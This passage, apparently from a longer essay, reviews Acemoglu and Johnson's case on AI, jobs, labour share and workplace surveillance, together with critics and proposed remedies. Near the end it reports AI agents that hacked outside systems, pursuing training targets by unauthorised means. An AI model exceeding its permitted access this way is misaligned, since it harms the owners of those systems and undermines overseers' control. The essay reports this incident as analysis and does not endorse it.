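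Customers use the products in less one-sided ways. In its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its model Claude, Anthropic sorts conversations into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user works through it with Claude or learns from it. Augmentation led by 57% to 43% in the first report, in February 2025. Automation was slightly ahead in the September 2025 report, by 49% to 47%, and augmentation led again in the January 2026 report, by 52% to 45%. But in the September 2025 report, automation made up 77% of use by businesses that had connected Claude to their own software. Those businesses are more like the employers in Acemoglu and Johnson's argument than people chatting with Claude are.

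These categories describe how people use Claude, not what happens to jobs. A lawyer who has Claude write a dull summary is automating a task, but may keep the job and spend the time on better work. An AI assistant that makes nine clerks as productive as ten counts as augmentation, even if the employer then dismisses the tenth.

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope, Jiang and colleagues (2025) at Stanford surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about how they wanted AI agents to be used in 844 tasks from their own jobs. They also had AI experts judge what agents could do. Workers favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks, even after thinking about the risk to their jobs and how much they enjoyed the work. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. In 45.2% of occupations, the most popular arrangement was an equal partnership between worker and AI agent.

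The team then matched tasks to start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator. About 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers did not much want to automate, whether or not agents could do them. This is evidence of a partial mismatch, since the other 59% were with tasks that workers did want to hand over. The start-ups are also not the large companies that Acemoglu and Johnson have in mind. The survey is stronger evidence against the idea that leaders impose automation on unwilling workers, because workers want a good deal of it, provided that they keep their jobs and choose which tasks to give up.

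It is harder to establish whether workers are keeping their jobs. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) gave an unemployment rate of 4.0%, which is low by historical standards and rules out mass replacement so far. The rate cannot show whether AI has made work scarcer in particular occupations, or whether high interest rates, trade or an ageing population explain the weak hiring. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs without replacing whole jobs.

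Companies attribute some layoffs to AI. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The count relies on the companies' own explanations, and executives may prefer to cite AI rather than admit that sales are falling. It also omits any people whom companies decided not to hire because of AI.

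Young workers may belong to that missing group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than for help. This is the most direct support for Acemoglu's view that the direction of AI matters for jobs, although a slump in hiring at technology companies could explain part of the decline.

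The fall in labour's share of income looks more dramatic. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) that pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The year may be the first below half since records began in 1929. This fits Acemoglu and Johnson's fears, but nobody yet knows how much of the decline AI caused. The share had been falling long before chatbots existed, and profits can rise for many reasons. Cowen also argues that including the stock companies give their staff reduces the long decline to about two percentage points, from 62% to 60%.

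### Whether AI is going toward surveillance

The 2023 accusation of surveillance rested largely on advertising. Facebook and Google earned more when they knew more about their users and held their attention longer. A company that charges for access to an AI model has less need to do either, so this part of the argument does not necessarily apply to AI.

It applies better to the workplace. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms. In the United States, 90% of firms used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, against an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. Many of these programs are simple and contain no AI, so the survey shows that employers are willing to monitor workers, but not that AI caused them to do so. The gap between Japan and the United States also suggests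 that employers can choose whether to use such programs.

Ravid, White, Tomczak and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples of workers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* and found that, on average, electronic monitoring did not improve performance and slightly increased stress. This supports Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that managers sometimes choose control over output. But those managers run warehouses, call centres and offices, and few of them belong to a vision oligarchy.

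### The 5% forecast and the dispute with The Economist

Acemoglu has paired these warnings with an unusually low forecast. In 2024 he estimated that AI would take over less than 5% of human work within ten years. The July essay explains the figure. Acemoglu expected AI to become able to automate simple office and mental tasks, about 20% of the work in the American economy, by the end of the 2020s. He thought companies would automate only about a quarter of that within the decade, because earlier technologies had spread slowly. New York and London had power stations by 1881, but only about half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. He expected work that needs judgement, social skill or contact with the physical world to take longer still to automate.

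The productivity gain is roughly the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average cost saving. The 2024 paper put the share at 4.6%, as Fast Company Middle East's *Daron Acemoglu thinks AI is solving the wrong problems* reported, and the gain at less than 0.53% over ten years. Those figures imply an average saving of about 11.5%. The other two rows below use invented assumptions to show how much the result depends on them.

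| Assumption | Share of the economy affected | Average saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's 2024 estimate | 4.6% | 11.5% | 0.53% |
| Companies automate all the simple office tasks | 20% | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| They also save half the cost | 20% | 50% | 10% |

The last row comes to about one percentage point a year, which would be a very large boom. Estimates based on real use of AI are close to that. Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, compared Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.06 percentage points a year with estimates of 0.7 to 1.2 based on Anthropic's usage data. In both approaches, AI affects work that accounts for 18% to 20% of wages. Adhikari attributes the gap to different figures for how much AI speeds up that work. People worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI in laboratory experiments and 9 to 12 times as fast in the usage data.

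The usage data probably overstate how much time AI saves, because people bring it tasks they expect it to do well, and conversation records leave out the time they later spend checking the answers. Under the simple formula, speed alone cannot explain a sixteenfold gap, because working 1.5 times as fast already saves a third of the time, and even an instant answer could only triple that saving. Most of the remaining difference must come from how much work companies hand over to AI, which is the part of Acemoglu's estimate that rests on historical analogy.

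In August 2026 The Economist attacked Acemoglu's work under a headline that called him "oddly unconvincing". Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique 'hit piece'* reported that the magazine singled out the 2024 forecast, which the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers had criticised, and that Acemoglu conceded he had not foreseen AI agents. The Economist also complained, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Extraordinary Machine*, that *Power and Progress* plays down how much richer technological progress has made the average person.

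Acemoglu called The Economist's article a "hit piece" and sent a letter, which the magazine published. According to Yıldız (2026), in *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt*, the letter said that if this was the best the magazine could do against 33 years of work, The Economist was the unconvincing one. Acemoglu also accused the magazine of doing the bidding of the big AI companies. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026) blamed the attack on his support for the working class. Neither Acemoglu nor Jacobin gives much reason to believe these claims about the magazine's motives, which have no bearing on whether the forecast is right.

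Smith, whom The Economist quoted without interviewing, made a more useful criticism. In another 2026 paper, Acemoglu and three co-authors argue that countries with low birth rates grow faster because a shortage of young workers encourages labour-saving technology. Smith asks how automation can raise wages and productivity in those countries if AI threatens wages and adds little to productivity. Acemoglu had already told Cowen that automation helps when workers are scarce. This answers the question about wages, since a robot that fills a vacancy displaces nobody, but it doesn't explain why Acemoglu's forecast for AI's effect on productivity is low.

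AI capabilities have moved well beyond the assumptions of 2024. Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a system that correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, against 36% for general physicians with reference books. Such diagnoses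 require the judgement that Acemoglu expected AI to acquire slowly.

The economy has changed much less. Output per hour in American business grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, at the low end of growth rates over the previous two years. Acemoglu told Cowen that models had improved faster than he expected but useful applications had developed slowly, and that he would now raise his estimates "but not radically". He conceded that agents might give small and medium-sized firms ready-made applications within two or three years, which he said would be a "game-changer". The forecast runs to 2034, so it has not failed, but its accuracy now depends almost entirely on companies being slow to use existing AI.

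If the forecast fails, who steers AI matters more. When AI takes over 5% of work, a poor choice of direction badly hurts some occupations but leaves most people's jobs much as they were. At 20% or more, such a choice affects incomes across the economy, and the few companies able to build the best models gain a great deal of bargaining power over everyone else.

Stronger AI would also take away one of Acemoglu's best arguments. He says that imitating people is a mistake partly because machines do it badly, so helping workers would produce more than replacing them. If AI learns to do whole jobs well, replacing workers will often be more profitable, and companies will do it without overestimating AI. Acemoglu would then have to defend machine usefulness on the grounds of who gains and who decides, even where it means somewhat less output.

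## Whether the direction of AI can be changed, and who should decide

Acemoglu and Johnson want governments, unions and civic groups to push companies toward technology that helps workers. Smith doubts that anybody can do this, and he found no case of it in the book. He argues that the book never shows that companies have a "menu of technologies" to choose from. Even if they do, inventors may not know which technologies will help workers. For example, leading experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists boomed as the new tools arrived.

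Acemoglu and Johnson suggest subsidising technologies that raise the labour share. Smith replies that a committee would have to guess the effects of inventions that do not exist yet, while Chinese companies would not have to wait for its decisions. Waiting to measure a technology's effect on the labour share would be of limited help, because the share can also change for reasons unrelated to technology. Suppose a firm pays $60 million in wages out of $100 million in value added. If a shortage pushes up its prices and value added rises to $125 million while wages stay the same, the labour share falls from 60% to 48%, even though the firm's technology has not changed.

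### Whether anyone can steer invention

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, go further than Smith. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that physics and economic incentives fix the order in which people discover technologies. They cite Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, who independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

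Barnett and colleagues accept that the United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but say this was easy because coal and gas could do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. They expect AI that replaces people to be as hard to resist as nuclear weapons were. A thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, whereas a cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room.

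Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that one company cannot prevent an invention by refusing to work on it. It is much weaker evidence about how much money an invention attracts or how employers use it. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and a twenty-year delay would cover half of somebody's career. Their nuclear example also leaves room for Acemoglu and Johnson's argument. If tools that help workers do nearly as well as machines that replace them, society can favour the tools without giving up much. The dispute is then about how much better the machines perform, and that gap will probably widen as AI improves.

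Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. Kulveit writes in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that humanity coordinates badly now but could learn to do it better. Both claims need examples to be useful.

### Renewable energy and HIV research

Acemoglu and Johnson's examples are renewable energy and HIV. In the late 1980s, AIDS was killing thousands of people, but there was little research into treatments, and many people blamed the patients. They say that writers such as Larry Kramer and Edmund White began to change how the public saw people with AIDS, and journalists and film-makers followed. Activists then organised and demanded research. Politicians and some leading scientists resisted at first but gave way, and millions of dollars went into the field. By the late 1990s there were drugs that slowed the disease, and by the early 2010s a combination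 of drugs gave most patients a more normal life.

Governments created the market for renewable energy. From 2000, Germany guaranteed producers of solar power a high fixed price for twenty years. Other countries added their own subsidies, and manufacturers, above all in China, learned to make panels cheaply. The cost of solar electricity fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023.

These cases show that public pressure and money can change what researchers and companies work on. But in both, it was easy to tell success from failure, because meters measure kilowatt-hours and clinical trials show whether patients live longer. Acemoglu and Johnson admit, in a passage that Smith quotes, that the effects of digital technologies on wages and surveillance are "much harder" to determine. They also call a tax on automation impractical for now, because officials could not reliably tell automation from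 other uses of software. HIV activists had another advantage. They wanted more research in a neglected field and did not have to turn anybody away from a profitable one.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, describe two programs that show how hard it can be to tell whether a program is pro-worker. A start-up and a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities built the first, which tells cleaners how to remove a stain and checks the finished work by camera. The second is the app Amazon uses to direct, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson guess that the technology is much the same and that the employers want different things from it. They cannot say whether employers will eventually use the first program as Amazon uses the second. A subsidy for the software would therefore support both kinds of use.

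### Choosing a technology or sharing its proceeds

In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu compares redistribution with changing technology. He uses a "utility-technology possibilities frontier", the set of best outcomes that different groups can reach by either route. On the frontier, one group can gain only if another loses. Institutions, markets, norms and ideologies determine where on the frontier a society ends up. The figures below are invented.

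| Invented example | Owners receive | Workers receive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Technology that helps workers | 40 | 55 | 95 |
| Automation, with transfers that waste half the money | 30 | 55 | 85 |
| Automation, with transfers that waste a tenth | 43 | 55 | 98 |

The technology that helps workers makes this society slightly poorer, but workers get 15 more. A government could instead keep automation, tax the owners and give workers the same 55. If half the money is lost, for example because the tax discourages investment, owners and society as a whole are better off with the technology that helps workers. If only a tenth is lost, keeping automation and taxing the owners is better. Much of the disagreement between Acemoglu and Smith is about which of these losses is more realistic.

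In the lecture, Acemoglu also makes a political argument for changing the technology. He argues that wealth brings political power, which the wealthy use to shape the next set of institutions. On that view, owners who receive 60 before tax may be able to abolish the transfers, while workers who earn 55 directly do not depend on them. He also thinks that small differences between societies can have large effects in times of disruption, and that this applies to present decisions about AI.

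None of this answers Smith's objection. The framework assumes that the technology in the second row exists and that somebody can recognise it.

### What counts as pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues call AI "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Of five kinds of technology, they consider only one clearly pro-worker.

| What the technology does | Example | Likely effect on workers |
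|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their present tasks | Electric cable stripper | Unclear, since prices may fall as output rises |
| Makes machines better at their present tasks | Improved cable stripper | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Automates tasks | Robot that installs cables | Less valuable expertise and a lower labour share |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Device that reads blood oxygen without a laboratory | Gains for some, more competition for others |
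| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks that need specialist installers | More valuable expertise and a higher labour share |

Acemoglu and colleagues' main real-world example is an AI assistant from Schneider Electric. A technician sends it a picture of faulty equipment, and a language model compares the problem with a large store of past cases, most of them documented by experienced electricians, and suggests what to try next. The assistant also drafts maintenance reports for engineers to correct, which has reportedly halved the time the reports take. They expect the tool to raise demand for electricians and engineers, but they have no wage data and concede that it could increase competition between novices and veterans.

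There is better evidence for a simpler tool. A Chinese delivery company added a program that turns speech into text and back, so that deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers could telephone customers. Their ratings had been lower than other couriers', and the program closed the gap. But although this tool has the best evidence, it created no new task, so it falls outside the one category that is supposed to be clearly pro-worker. Other couriers may also have lost orders to the couriers who used it.

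Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, thinks this exposes a contradiction. Expertise earns more when it is scarce, and a tool that spreads it makes it less scarce. Education also reduced the premium for being able to read once schools taught everybody, but people don't consider schools bad for workers.

Ride-hailing apps are a good test of the definition. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the average for all workers. Acemoglu and colleagues do not call the apps pro-worker, although the apps opened the trade to many people who evidently preferred it to their alternatives. Gans is right that the definition favours workers who already have scarce skills. The definition helps predict who will lose from a technology, but a government would need other reasons to decide whose losses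 matter most.

### How the remedies are meant to work

Gans also asks which market failure the proposed AI policies would correct. Governments intervened against fossil fuels because their price left out the cost of pollution, but he doesn't see the AI policies as tied to a particular failure. This criticism is only partly fair, because Acemoglu and colleagues point out that some firms pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, which gives managers a reason to automate those jobs first. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker earns $50 an hour but could produce and earn only $35 in another job, and that a machine can do the same work for $45. If the firm automates the job, it saves $5 an hour and the worker loses $15, so together they are $10 an hour worse off.

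The tax system can cause similar waste. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that American tax law taxes hiring people much more heavily than buying software to replace them. Suppose, for illustration, that taxes add 25% to the cost of labour and 5% to the cost of software. A worker who costs $50,000 before tax then costs the firm $62,500, while a program that costs $59,000 before tax costs it $61,950, so the firm gains by replacing the worker. Equal rates would remove this incentive and would most discourage so-so automation, which saves little to begin with. This is the best of the proposals because nobody has to judge individual inventions, but it would not create new tasks.

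Acemoglu and Johnson would rely mostly on public money to change the direction of AI. Washington spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, a tiny amount compared with the companies' budgets. But government insurance pays for 43% of American health care, and public funds pay for 92% of spending on schools, so officials could ask for tools that help nurses and teachers without regulating the whole software market. Congress has changed an industry's technology this way before. In 2009 it passed a law to pay hospitals that adopted electronic records and penalise those that did not, and the share of hospitals with them rose from about 10% to nearly all within a decade. The law's purpose was not to help workers, however, and many doctors complain about the extra typing.

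Acemoglu and colleagues also propose funding research and prize competitions, in which officials set a goal and many teams try to reach it. Public demonstration projects could then test the results in ordinary schools and hospitals. The researchers are helping to develop a program that reads pupils' quiz answers and suggests groups and lesson plans to the teacher, and they plan to try it first in a large Indian state. Such trials matter because some combinations of people and AI do worse than either alone.

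Other remedies target the companies' business models. A digital advertising tax would make it less profitable to collect data and hold people's attention, which would encourage companies to charge for subscriptions instead. The tax might reduce surveillance, but it would hardly affect AI agents sold to employers. The argument for stricter antitrust enforcement is that start-ups tend to build what the dominant firms will buy. The effect of enforcement on automation is uncertain, since smaller rivals may find automation just as profitable.

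Acemoglu and Johnson also want people to own their data and be able to sell it. The 2026 paper extends this to expertise, because firms increasingly train AI on recordings of their own employees' work. A legal right to that expertise would let workers refuse this use of their work or demand payment for it. But one clerk's refusal achieves little if a colleague in the same job agrees, so data markets would probably need something like a union to bargain for everyone.

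### Wage subsidies, bargaining and the left

Smith would rather raise workers' incomes directly and let companies choose their own technology. He suggests wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income, and sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate pay for a whole industry. If a firm's invention lets it hire more people at higher wages, the firm would get a larger subsidy, so officials would not have to predict which inventions will help workers.

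A wage subsidy makes people cheaper to employ, whereas sectoral bargaining makes them more expensive, which strengthens the incentive to replace them unless the union also has a say in how machines are used. Hollywood screenwriters won such a say in the agreement that ended their 2023 strike. It lets them use AI if the studio consents, but stops studios from requiring it. The union changed how employers could use the technology, but not what inventors built.

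Critics on the left think Acemoglu relies too little on this kind of power. Jacobin has called his proposals "all too vague". *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026), Jacobin's review of his latest book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, takes his case for institutional reform seriously but argues that it needs a fuller account of class and worker organisation. Wang Yilin (汪毅霖, 2026) is harsher, calling the programme a new utopia in *工人阶级自由主义* ("Working-Class Liberalism"). Acemoglu hopes that citizens will reach shared prosperity through deliberation, but Wang argues that workers won their gains through struggle and bargaining power, which has been weak since the 1980s. Wang adds that people with unequal power do not deliberate as equals, and that an ageing population gives companies even more reason to replace labour.

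The word "vague" doesn't fit the tax proposal, but it does fit much of the rest. The 2026 paper has only one paragraph on workers' voice, which mentions unions but does not say how they would regain members or what they could force a company to do. But Wang goes too far in concluding that reform without revolution is politically hopeless. A strong union and a contract to renegotiate were enough for the screenwriters to win changes.

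### Who should decide

In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside systems, Acemoglu (2026), in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, offered an explanation that did not involve superintelligence. As Gans summarises it, the agents pursued targets learned in training, but no target can specify everything its designers want, and the agents met theirs by unauthorised means. Acemoglu described the result as "a brittle house of cards" that becomes more likely to fail as people demand more of it. He also asked whose objectives AI should serve, since the interests of AI's leaders differ from those of American workers and of people in poor countries. He proposed confining AI to safe uses, much as laboratories contain dangerous pathogens.

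Gans replied that an AI can be both distorted and superintelligent, a combination AI safety researchers have long feared. He mainly objected to confinement, arguing that if governments had required it from the start, most people would never have used AI and only a few would have experimented with it. Gans, who admits that having his own AI start-up biases him, would rather deal with harms as they appear, as societies do with flawed people.

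Strict regulation is a serious problem for Acemoglu, because the companies best able to comply are the ones he already considers too powerful. The comparison between AI agents and people is weak, because a fault in a popular model appears wherever the model is used, while one dishonest clerk can do only limited damage. Limiting what an AI agent can access would hinder experimentation less than limiting who may use one. For example, a hospital can let an AI read patients' records without letting it change prescriptions.

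In October, Acemoglu asked on Twitter why experts should decide the future of a technology that is supposed to transform everyone's life. He listed the usual reasons: politics is too polarised, AI is too complicated for most citizens, competition disciplines the companies, and their leaders are ethical enough. He found these unconvincing, and said that polarisation can be overcome and that big decisions sometimes bring societies together. The argument from complexity is also weak, since people don't need to understand a neural network to have a view on being filmed at work. But voters are also customers, and many passengers would welcome cheap driverless taxis that put drivers out of work, so a democratic decision about AI need not favour workers.

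American politicians have so far concentrated on other dangers. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These steps carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which concerns the speed of AI rather than its direction. None of the main provisions concerns wages, automation or monitoring at work.

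The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, comes closer to addressing Acemoglu's complaint because it would outlaw the industry's most ambitious goal. But employers could still use less capable AI to replace or monitor their workers.
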